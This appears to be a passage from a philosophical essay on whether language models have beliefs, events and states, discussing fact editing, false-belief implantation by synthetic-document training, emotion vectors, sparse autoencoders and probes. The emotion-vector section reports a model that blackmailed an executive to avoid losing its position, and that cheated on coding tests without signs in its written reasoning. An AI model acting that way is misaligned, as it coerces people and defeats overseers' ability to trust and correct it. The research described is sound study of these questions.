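The network's *disposition* to produce the pattern does last, so it is a better candidate. The authors object that such dispositions are not separate enough. In their example, a butler claims to have spent the evening at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he infers that the butler is lying. He may have used only one of these beliefs, or both. In Network A, the same weights underlie all the dispositions, so it is hard to see what would make it true that one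 played a causal role and another did not.

### Two premises

Ramsey and colleagues did not claim that there are no beliefs. They claimed that this would follow *if* networks of the right sort turned out to be correct, and they expected some readers to reject the networks instead. The argument depends on two premises:

1. Beliefs, as people ordinarily conceive of them, have to satisfy propositional modularity.
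2. Human memory is a network in which information is spread across the weights and hidden units have no clear meaning of their own, and this is a fact about psychology, not just about the hardware that psychology runs on.

The philosopher Radu Bogdan denies the first premise. He regards everyday psychology as a way for people to gather and share information about one another, and argues that using it doesn't commit us to any particular design of the mind. Stich himself later became more cautious about what everyday psychology is. In *What is folk psychology?* (1994), he and Ravenscroft argue that the phrase "folk psychology", on which arguments against belief rely, is ambiguous in an important way. A dispositionalist can also explain what changed during Henry's nap. Henry woke up no longer inclined to look in the refrigerator or to tell anyone that the keys were there, which could be true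 even if no part of his brain had stored that fact alone.

Alice's case is harder, because people do distinguish going to the office for e-mail from going to see the assistant. But the difference might lie in what happened that morning rather than in two separately stored states. If she rehearsed a question for her assistant while putting on her coat and never thought of her e-mail, that is some evidence that she went to see the assistant. So each belief could fail to be a separate part of the system, even though the deliberation that draws on beliefs is a particular sequence of events.

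People could also be wrong about how beliefs work and still be right that beliefs exist. Ptolemy was badly mistaken about the planets, but the planets he described exist. But chemists concluded that phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off, does not exist. Ramsey and colleagues admit that nobody has a general rule for telling such cases apart, and that the answer depends on how different the things described by the old theory seem from those described by the new one. Frances Egan argues in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995) that a scientific theory can fail to support an everyday category without refuting it. Quantum physics does not support our ordinary picture of medium-sized objects, but it doesn't follow that there are no tables or chairs.

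Many critics objected to the second premise because Network A was a toy model. Some doubted that anyone could train such a network on even a few thousand propositions, an objection that language models have since made obsolete. Others pointed out that we can tell Henry where the keys are, while Network A would need extensive retraining to learn one more sentence.

Critics also suggested that networks might store propositions separately in a way nobody had noticed. A word processor, for example, may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory and still be able to delete only that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding such a hidden system would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought it was up to the critics to show that one existed. Researchers can now look for one by trying to change single facts in much larger networks.

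### Rewriting one fact

An early attempt was *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They worked with GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019 that continues "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". To find which parts of the model mattered for this answer, they used a method called causal tracing. They ran the model normally and recorded its activations, then ran it again with random noise added to the numbers representing "Space Needle", which made it much less likely to answer "Seattle". They repeated the noisy run many times, restoring a different original activation each time. Restoring activations in the middle layers, at the last text token (a word or piece of a word) of the subject's name, was especially effective at bringing the answer back.

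Those layers contain large tables of weights. Meng and colleagues treated one such table, W, as a memory that turns a "key" k, which stands for a subject, into a "value" v, which stands for what the model associates with that subject. To give one subject's key, k\*, a new value, v\*, they made a change of this form:

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)uᵀ

Here u is a list of numbers for which uᵀk\* = 1 and uᵀk is as close to 0 as possible for other keys. The new table therefore turns k\* into exactly v\*, while its output for other keys stays almost the same. With such an edit, the researchers got the model to write as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

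An edit of this form can change nearly every number in the table and still mostly affect one subject. So even when a network spreads many facts over the same weights, someone can change one fact largely without changing the others. Functional discreteness therefore doesn't require a separate place for each fact, which partly answers Ramsey and colleagues.

However, the edit seems to isolate a habit of completing certain sentences, and a belief normally involves more than that. Meng and colleagues noted that their edits work in only one direction. Changing what the model associates with the Space Needle does not change what it gives as the iconic landmark in Seattle, which requires a second edit. We would be puzzled by a person who accepted a statement in one direction and rejected it in the other.

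It is also doubtful that these methods reveal where a model stores a fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found that causal tracing was almost no help in predicting which layer would be best to edit. Edits often worked well in layers other than the one that tracing had picked out. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model stored the fact in the edited layer. Similarly, someone can level a crooked hanging mobile by adding a weight to any of several arms, so leveling it doesn't show that the chosen arm caused the tilt.

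### Planting a belief with its consequences

A model that really believed cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F would not only repeat the number but also use it when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested for such effects after trying to implant 24 false facts in the language model Llama 3.3 70B. They used persuasive prompts, a recent method of editing the model directly, and further training on 40,000 invented articles, textbook pages and other documents that treated the false fact as true. They then checked whether the model applied the fact in related tasks, whether it maintained the fact when challenged, and whether its activations resembled those for ordinary knowledge.

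Direct editing did badly throughout, often implanting one aspect or consequence of a fact without the others. The comparison may be a little unfair to direct editing, because each fact came with a story several paragraphs long, which the researchers had to break into single-sentence edits. A prompted model used the fact in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. Training on documents usually succeeded on all these tests, unless the fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world. For example, a model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text containing the law, the model correctly identified it as false. On Schwitzgebel's account, this would be a borderline case of belief.

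A model can state a claim without showing the rest of the pattern that goes with believing it. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained the same model to answer as historical figures such as Darwin. It stayed in character on 98 per cent of questions about who it was. But when it made an outdated claim that the character would have accepted, and was then told that many experts disagreed, it stood by the claim only 14 per cent of the time.

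If a researcher can change one claim in a model without changing anything else, the model may fail to draw the claim's consequences. A forum post, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, describes training Llama models with three billion and eight billion weights on documents about three absurd claims. The author used a probe, a simple program that estimates from a model's activations whether it treats a sentence as true, on a scale from 0 to 1. After training on wrong instructions for baking cakes, the smaller model's score for the false claim rose by 0.53, and its average score for sentences that the claim would make more likely rose by 0.27, but its scores for some unrelated sentences also changed. The larger model's scores for unrelated sentences were more stable, and its score for the false claim rose by 0.38, but its average for the related sentences fell by 0.02. This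 is only a hint that keeping unrelated beliefs stable can conflict with drawing consequences, because each group had only twenty sentences and the larger model did draw consequences from another of the false claims, that the results of mathematics depend on where you are.

Training a model on one subject can cause unwanted changes in its answers about others. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-14B on invented documents about AI systems with odd habits, such as promoting themselves. Before this training, the model gave Harry Potter a 1 per cent chance of being real and the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, 3 per cent. Afterwards it gave them 55 and 53 per cent, although the documents were not about either.

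One might infer that the model's beliefs are so entangled that nobody can change one without disturbing others. But some of the damage came from the method of training. Nutter and colleagues also trained an earlier version of the model, from before its developers had taught it to behave as an assistant. They took the resulting change in the weights, Δ, and added it to the weights of the finished model, θ:

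θ_new = θ + Δ

They call this grafting. In a separate test with five false claims, grafting planted the claims somewhat less strongly than ordinary training (82 out of 100, compared with 93) but avoided 73 per cent of the confusion about made-up entities. So part of the confusion was not a necessary result of changing a belief.

Δ is a separate item in the sense that subtracting it gives back the old model exactly, but the researchers can subtract it only because they kept a copy. If the model believes anything, it also believes that Paris is in France, and nobody has a Δ for that belief. David Chalmers has proposed a programme for identifying such attitudes from a network's inner workings, but even if it succeeded, that would not require each attitude to have its own part of the network.

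Researchers can change facts in a trained network one at a time, but only approximately. Their successes show that fairly selective changes are possible even when information is spread over shared weights, but not that the network stored each fact separately before the edit. Narrow edits leave out much of what goes with believing something, while training that includes more of it may also change things nobody meant to change.

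In a recent experiment, each false fact had its own sentence in the prompt, but the model used the same weights for all of them. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts. Each document came after a prompt that stated its fact in a marked place. They then put new false facts there, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and asked questions that depended on them. They measured how often the model acted on the fact without mentioning that the prompt had supplied it. On simple questions, this rate rose from 9 per cent before training to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. With the training settings they chose, the model was no more likely than before to accept a false fact that was missing from the prompt. When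 challenged, it also gave up the facts in the prompt more easily than a model that had learned a single fact from documents.

The sentence in the prompt resembles a line on Stich's screen. A researcher can add or remove it by itself, it has a meaning, and it affects what the model does. But it has these effects only because training on thousands of other facts has changed how the model responds to sentences in that place. Without the rest of the model, the sentence would not be a belief, just as the last thing Mrs T could say about McKinley was not a belief.

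## What inside a language model happens at a moment, and what lasts?

A false sentence in a language model's prompt lasts for one conversation, while the weights that give it its effect stay the same through millions of conversations. Neither is an event, as a pang is. But the model also carries out computations at particular moments, and engineers can count these exactly, which neuroscientists can't do with decisions or glimpses in a brain. So it should be easier in a language model than in a person to tell which parts could be mental events and which could be mental states.

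### One step

Suppose the sister types "My brother finishes work at six. When should I ring him?" The program divides her message into text tokens, and the model then writes its answer one text token at a time. For each text token, the model computes a long list of numbers called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes this list as a shared memory that every layer of the network reads from and writes to. At first the list contains little more than which text token is in that position. After the last layer, a fixed table of weights converts the list into a score for every text token in the model's vocabulary. The program chooses one with a high score, adds it to the text and starts the next step.

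The layers can also consult earlier text tokens, through a mechanism called attention. When the model processed the word "six", each layer computed two further lists from the numbers there, a "key" k and a "value" v. At a later text token t, the layer computes a "query" q, compares it with the keys so far, and adds up the values, giving most weight to those whose keys match best:

outputₜ = Σₛ αₜₛvₛ, where αₜₛ is proportional to exp(qₜ · kₛ / √d)

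The sum covers every text token s up to and including t, and d is the length of a key. If the model is about to name a time, its query may match the key at "six", and the value stored there affects what it writes. The model computes these keys and values afresh for each conversation, unlike the ones Meng and colleagues looked for in the weights.

| Part | How long it lasts | Category |
|---|---|---|
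| weights | until someone retrains or deletes the model | lasting state |
| computing the activations at one text token | a fraction of a second | event |
| the activations themselves | until the program has used them | brief state, which that event produces |
| stored keys and values | until the conversation ends or the program clears them | state that lasts for many steps |
| text of the conversation | as long as someone keeps it | a record, so neither an event nor a state |
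| writing a whole answer | seconds or minutes | event, complete only when the answer is |

When nobody is using the model, the weights are still stored on a disk, but there are no activations. A sleeping brain, by contrast, stays active. If a language model has beliefs, an idle one is like the person O'Shaughnessy imagined, who keeps her beliefs while nothing mental is happening.

The stored keys and values also provide a real case of the duplicates that Marcus wrote about. To save memory, a program can delete them in the middle of a conversation and later recompute them from the text. The new numbers match the old ones, apart from rounding. Whether they are the originals or duplicates has a clear answer, as it does for kidneys. But if the model believes that the brother finishes at six, it would be strange to conclude that it lost this belief and then acquired another exactly like it. We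 can track and count the stored numbers, but we don't seem to count beliefs by counting them. This supports Marcus, at least for beliefs that depend on a conversation.

### Where the attitudes would be

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a neural network's occurrent attitudes, those active at a given moment, would lie in its activations, and its dispositional attitudes, which last, would lie in its weights. The network's counterpart to his standing belief that Paris is the capital of France would be in the weights. Its counterpart to his judging that France has won more medals than Australia would be a pattern of activations. Chalmers prefers to call the active attitude a "judgment" and to keep "belief" for the lasting one, which agrees with the earlier discussion of the verbs.

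Chalmers thinks researchers can first look for what he calls "generalized propositional attitudes" in networks and leave open whether networks have minds. These are attitudes in a sense that doesn't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal.

The proposal works well for general knowledge but less well for the brother's working hours. The model learned these from the sister's message, so they aren't in its weights, and they aren't active while it is writing a sentence about something else. Yet the model can still use them ten paragraphs later, because the stored keys and values are still there. If it has an attitude to the brother's working hours, that attitude is dispositional but isn't in the weights. Calling the stored values "activations", because the model computed them from activations, would mean that some activations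 belong to inactive attitudes. It seems better to say that a language model has two kinds of lasting condition, one that it keeps between conversations and one that lasts only during a conversation.

### A log of thoughts

Chalmers's main challenge to researchers is to build a "thought log", a system that would take a full description of a network's computations and list the network's attitudes as they come and go. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgment with 80 per cent confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

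The idea comes from Lewis's thought experiment about a man called Karl. We know everything about Karl as a physical system but nothing about what he believes, wants or means, and we have to work that out from the physical facts. Lewis thought nobody could really do this, because we don't have that sort of knowledge about a person. Chalmers points out that we nearly have it for a language model, since every weight and activation is available. But researchers lack a complete theory of what it takes for a physical system to have an attitude with a certain content.

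Dispositional beliefs pose a further obstacle. Someone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that Paris is in France *or* the moon is made of cheese, and likewise for any other claim put after the "or", so the list of beliefs has no end. Chalmers suggests logging only occurrent attitudes, or only the most important ones, or letting users search for attitudes that meet a certain condition.

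Episodes are easier to log because each one happens during a step or series of steps, and a conversation has a limited number of steps. The endless beliefs about Paris don't each need a step, or anything else of their own. They also don't fit the format of a log, because each of Lewis's entries records what Karl believes "at time t". If the entry is for a judgment, t is when he made it, but if it is for a standing belief, t is just one of the times when he believed it. The log could repeat that entry for every other moment of his adult life.

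Restricting the log to what is active doesn't entirely solve the problem. If a pattern of activations represents "Paris is in France", we still need a reason to deny that it also represents "Paris is in France or pigs can fly". A natural answer is that it represents only what the later layers use, but then the length of the log depends on how finely we describe that use.

Some language models already produce something like a log, because their developers trained them to write out their reasoning before they answer. Each sentence of this reasoning has a definite place in the text, and no one has to decode it. But Chalmers notes that what models write about their reasons is often wrong and usually incomplete.

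### Emotion vectors

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for a different sort of episode in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "desperate" and "brooding". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character felt that emotion. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations from the fiftieth token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.

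If āₑ is the average list of activations for the stories about emotion e, the vector for that emotion is roughly

vₑ = āₑ − (average of ā over all 171 emotions)

The subtraction removes features the stories share simply because they are stories. The researchers also removed the main patterns of variation they found in unemotional texts. They measured how strongly an emotion vector is active at a given token by how far the activations there extend in the vector's direction.

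The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams but kept the user's tone just as cheerful, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, especially just before the model's reply.

The researchers tested whether the vectors affect what the model does by asking it to choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders. They converted the 4,032 choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (r = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (r = −0.74).

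The researchers then tested whether the vectors influence the choices, which correlations like these don't show. They used steering, adding an emotion vector to the model's activations while it processed the descriptions of half the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, a player with a 212-point lead wins about 77 per cent of the time. Across the 35 vectors tested, those that correlated most strongly with preference in the first experiment also tended to change it most in the second (r = 0.85).

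This is good evidence that the patterns have effects in the model, but it is less clear that they put the model into a blissful or hostile condition. The researchers steered at the text tokens that described an activity, so they may have changed how pleasant the activity appeared to be without changing the model's own condition.

Other experiments avoid this difficulty because the researchers steered throughout the task. In one, an early version of the model works as an email assistant that is about to lose its position and has learned of an executive's affair. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), it resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of runs without steering. Adding the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. In programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly, the "desperate" vector increased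 cheating, sometimes with no sign of agitation in the written reasoning, so a thought log based on that text would have missed the vector's influence.

### Does the emotion last?

The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current token. During a user's message they tend to reflect the user's emotion, and during the reply they tend to reflect the assistant's. Their values just before the reply predicted its emotional tone better (r = 0.87) than their values at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59). When the model writes a story, they track the character's feelings, and may return to tracking the assistant's when the story ends. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the same vectors represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and fictional characters.

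Some information carries over from earlier in a conversation. When a user said that a marriage had been going well or badly, and then described an anniversary party in the same words either way, activity in the later layers still differed a little during the description. But the researchers found no vector that stayed active throughout a conversation because the assistant was, say, sad.

The researchers also searched directly for a lasting emotional state. They produced dialogues in which a character had one of 15 emotions but might hide it, talk about something neutral or discuss other people, and trained a classifier to identify the emotion from the activations. It was right 76 per cent of the time when the character hid the emotion and 39 per cent when the topic was neutral, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. But when they ran the classifier on ordinary documents, the passages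 it responded to most strongly had little emotional content, and even there its responses were weak. They concluded that it had probably learned peculiarities of the dialogues it was trained on, rather than a lasting emotional state.

A person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but in the model the "sad" vector may become inactive during that sentence and active again afterwards. The researchers point out that attention would make this possible, because the model can retrieve what it computed when the bad news arrived and doesn't have to keep a pattern active. If there is a lasting emotional condition, it may be implicit in the stored keys and values, or take a form that their methods could not detect. They add that persistence may be the wrong thing to expect of an emotion in a system built like this.

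The lasting condition might instead be a disposition. The sister's winter of sadness consisted partly in the felt sadness coming back again and again. Similarly, bad news in a conversation, together with the model's weights, makes the "sad" vector likely to return. A low reading at one token shows that the vector is inactive there, but the disposition may remain, as with Wittgenstein's spot checks.

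The comparison is weaker for an ache or a pang of sadness, which lasts only while some process is occurring. There may be no such process in the model between activations of the vector, so if the model has anything like a mood, it is more like a tendency than an ache.

Training can also give a model a tendency of this kind that outlasts any conversation. The researchers compared Sonnet 4.5 with the version that existed before Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant. Just before its replies, Sonnet 4.5 had higher values for "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" and lower ones for "playful" and "exuberant". The change was similar for neutral and upsetting questions (r = 0.90). In a person we would call this temperament. The tendency is stored in the weights and affects which episodes are likely.

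Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" and say that their results do not show that the model feels anything. They note that it has no heart rate, hormones or facial expressions, and that the vectors apply equally to several characters, whereas people have emotions from a single point of view. They acknowledge that this last result may be partly due to their method, because they extracted the vectors from third-person stories. A vector that averages over thousands of fictional characters would be poorly suited to finding something peculiar to the assistant.

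In the April study, the vectors mostly reflected the user's emotions while the model was processing the user's message. Gurnee and colleagues used a different method in July 2026 and report that, after training as an assistant, the model shows signs of the assistant's own reactions at this stage, such as empathy or concern about safety. The two results are compatible, since the model could represent both, but the July result makes it less safe to conclude that nothing in the model is specific to the assistant.

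### How many features are there?

The emotion researchers chose their 171 words in advance. Another method, the sparse autoencoder, produces a list of patterns that nobody has specified. It is a small additional network that takes a list of activations x, turns it into a much longer list f in which nearly every number is zero, and then tries to reconstruct x from f. In a common version,

f = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Df + c

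where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make two things small at once: the error in the reconstruction, |x − x̂|², and the total of the numbers in f, multiplied by a penalty λ. Each position in f is called a feature, and D is called the dictionary because it contains one direction in the activations for each feature.

Chalmers describes the best-known application of dictionary learning, which was to an earlier model called Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest dictionary had 34 million features, with only about 100 active at a time. Just under half of the features seemed to have a meaning people could understand, though Claude itself did the interpreting. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge.

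The researchers chose the number of features, 34 million, rather than discovering it in the model. They set it before training the dictionary, and λ influenced how many features could be active together. The dictionary had features for just over half of London's 32 boroughs, and Chalmers thinks a larger one might have features for more of them. A larger dictionary might also split one feature for bridges into separate features for suspension bridges and bridges in films. So although the model has a definite number of layers, it does not seem to have a definite number of features.

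The researchers chose how many features to look for, but they discovered what those features correspond to. For example, they found that a certain direction in the activations corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge and makes the model write about it.

The bridge feature can be active on a thousand occasions, so it is a type, and the occasions are its tokens. Someone looking for individual thoughts should count the occasions. That count is definite, since the feature is either above zero at a text token or not, but it may not be the number of thoughts. If the feature is active at five text tokens in a row while the model writes the bridge's name, there are five activations, but it would be natural to speak of one thought of the bridge, just as a kiss that lasts for many frames of a film is one kiss.

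Features also aren't whole thoughts. Chalmers points out that the concepts of killing and of humans could both be active whether the model represents an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Not every feature is a concept, either. One is active when the model flatters its user, and it may correspond to something more like a character trait, since a person can be a flatterer without ever thinking about flattery.

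### Words that the model is ready to write

Gurnee and colleagues identify patterns by what they make the model likely to write. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which introduces their study to general readers, gives the example of a person who plans a shopping trip while circuits in her brain adjust her posture. She can describe the plan and reason with it, but she is unaware of the adjustments. The researchers wanted to know whether language models contain a similar division.

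Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations h at layer ℓ and text token t would affect the final layer, both at that text token and at later ones, t′. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Multiplying the activations by this table, and then by the fixed table that produces the vocabulary scores, gives a ranked list of the words that such activations generally make the model more likely to produce. The averaging is meant to separate what the model is ready to write from what it is writing in one context.

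In one example, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It wrote only the numbers, but the lens also picked out "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the instructions nor the answer. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, describes another example, in which the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence. The lens showed 9 and then 7. A thought log should contain sequences like this, since each result comes at a particular place in the text and the second depends on the first.

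The researchers also replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model was processing a Spanish passage. The model then answered that the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it could still continue the passage in Spanish. The commentary also includes a replication by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, in which he reproduced some of the study's findings on another model.

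A language model's readiness to write a word is a disposition, but it belongs to activations that exist only briefly. Chalmers's two categories therefore overlap, because a pattern can be active now and still be defined by what it would lead to. The model enters a state of readiness at a particular moment, much as a pistol, once cocked, is ready to fire for a few seconds.

The number of concepts counted as active again depends partly on choice. The vocabulary has more words than the residual stream has numbers, so many different combinations of words can add up to the same activations. To get a definite list, the researchers have to limit how many words a combination may include, and they call that limit "somewhat arbitrary". They estimate that about 25 concepts can be active together.

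The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory that inspired the study, think this number is too high. In their theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a "global workspace" that many specialised brain processes can read. People can hold only three or four items in working memory, and several words on the model's list may belong to one idea. Further analysis found roughly six coherent ideas at a time, usually one or two in each layer. These ideas changed abruptly when the topic changed.

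Dehaene and colleagues also asked whether an idea enters the model's workspace all at once or by degrees. They think its strength may vary, as it does with the emotion vectors, but that it should be either in the workspace or not. In additional tests, the early layers represented both readings of ambiguous evidence, and the later ones settled sharply on one. Dehaene and colleagues do not regard this as a complete demonstration, but it is closer to a sudden decision than anything in the monkey recordings, where the combined activity rose and fell before a choice.

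Brain cells keep an idea active by sending signals back and forth, whereas a language model has almost no activity of that kind. Its computation for each token runs from the first layer to the last and then stops. If the model seems to hold an idea in mind for a paragraph, it has to produce that idea again at each token.

### What a reading shows

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect whether a model represents a certain proposition, and the probe gives a high reading. Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of evidence that the activations represent the proposition. The first is information, meaning that the activation pattern occurs when the proposition is true. The second is use, meaning that the pattern guides what the system goes on to do. A probe alone provides only the first, and correlations are easy to find in a large network.

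Researchers can sometimes show that a network uses the information a probe detects in its activations. In one experiment that Chalmers describes, a team trained a network to play the board game Othello, and a probe could detect from its activations whether there was a black tile on a given square. When the team altered the activations so that the probe would indicate a white tile there, the network made moves that suited a white tile. This is good evidence that, at that point in the game, the network represented a black tile on that square before the team altered its activations.

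Showing that a model has a lasting belief is harder. In the role-play study by Sturgeon and colleagues, a model trained to answer as Darwin and others rarely stood by their outdated claims. The study also used a probe. It covered 15 characters (ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras). For each character, the researchers wrote 120 false statements the character would have accepted, such as that an invisible aether carries light waves, and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

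They trained the probe on 800 true and 800 false statements about other things. It read the activations at the last text token of each new statement, and they rescaled its score s so that the average falsehood got 0 and the average truth got 1:

calibrated score = (s − s_false) / (s_true − s_false)

Training Llama 3.3 70B on a character's answers raised the score of that character's false beliefs by only 0.05. A more thorough method, which also trains the model on descriptions of itself written in character, raised it by 0.12. The largest increase, 0.28, came from training a model on bad medical advice, which is unrelated to historical characters but is known to make models behave badly in many other ways. That model's score rose most for statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible for them.

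The two models ranked differently on probe scores and on behaviour. When challenged, the model with the more thorough character training stood by its false claims slightly more often than the model trained on bad advice (62 per cent of the time against 56 per cent), although its probe scores had risen less than half as much. Among the more lightly trained characters, a statement's probe score only weakly predicted whether the model would defend it (r = 0.21).

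The researchers warn that the probe may detect how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than whether the model believes it. Their results make this plausible. After the lighter training, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 on average, only 0.05 of which came from the training. They must already have scored much higher than ordinary falsehoods before the model was trained to play any character, perhaps because people once wrote them down in earnest. The training on bad advice also changed which direction in the activations separated true statements from false ones, so the researchers had to train a new probe for that model. If an old probe gives a different reading after training, it may only be because the model now encodes truth differently.

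Even a perfect probe would read only what happens while the model processes a statement the researcher gives it. To conclude that the model has a lasting belief, researchers need similar results across different wordings and occasions, and evidence that the belief affects the model's answers about other things. Some readings show neither such an event nor a lasting state. For example, the high readings from the classifier that seemed to detect hidden emotions probably came from accidental features of the dialogues.

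When the evidence supports a lasting state, we can still ask which thing is in that state. For an opinion, Wittgenstein's answer was the person, Mr N.N. With a language model there are several candidates. The weights are the same in every conversation, so a belief that depends on them belongs to the model in general. A prompt that tells the model to be Darwin doesn't change the weights, so any lasting state it produces belongs only to that conversation. The same model may be playing Aristotle for another user at the same time. The Darwin state ends when someone deletes the prompt.
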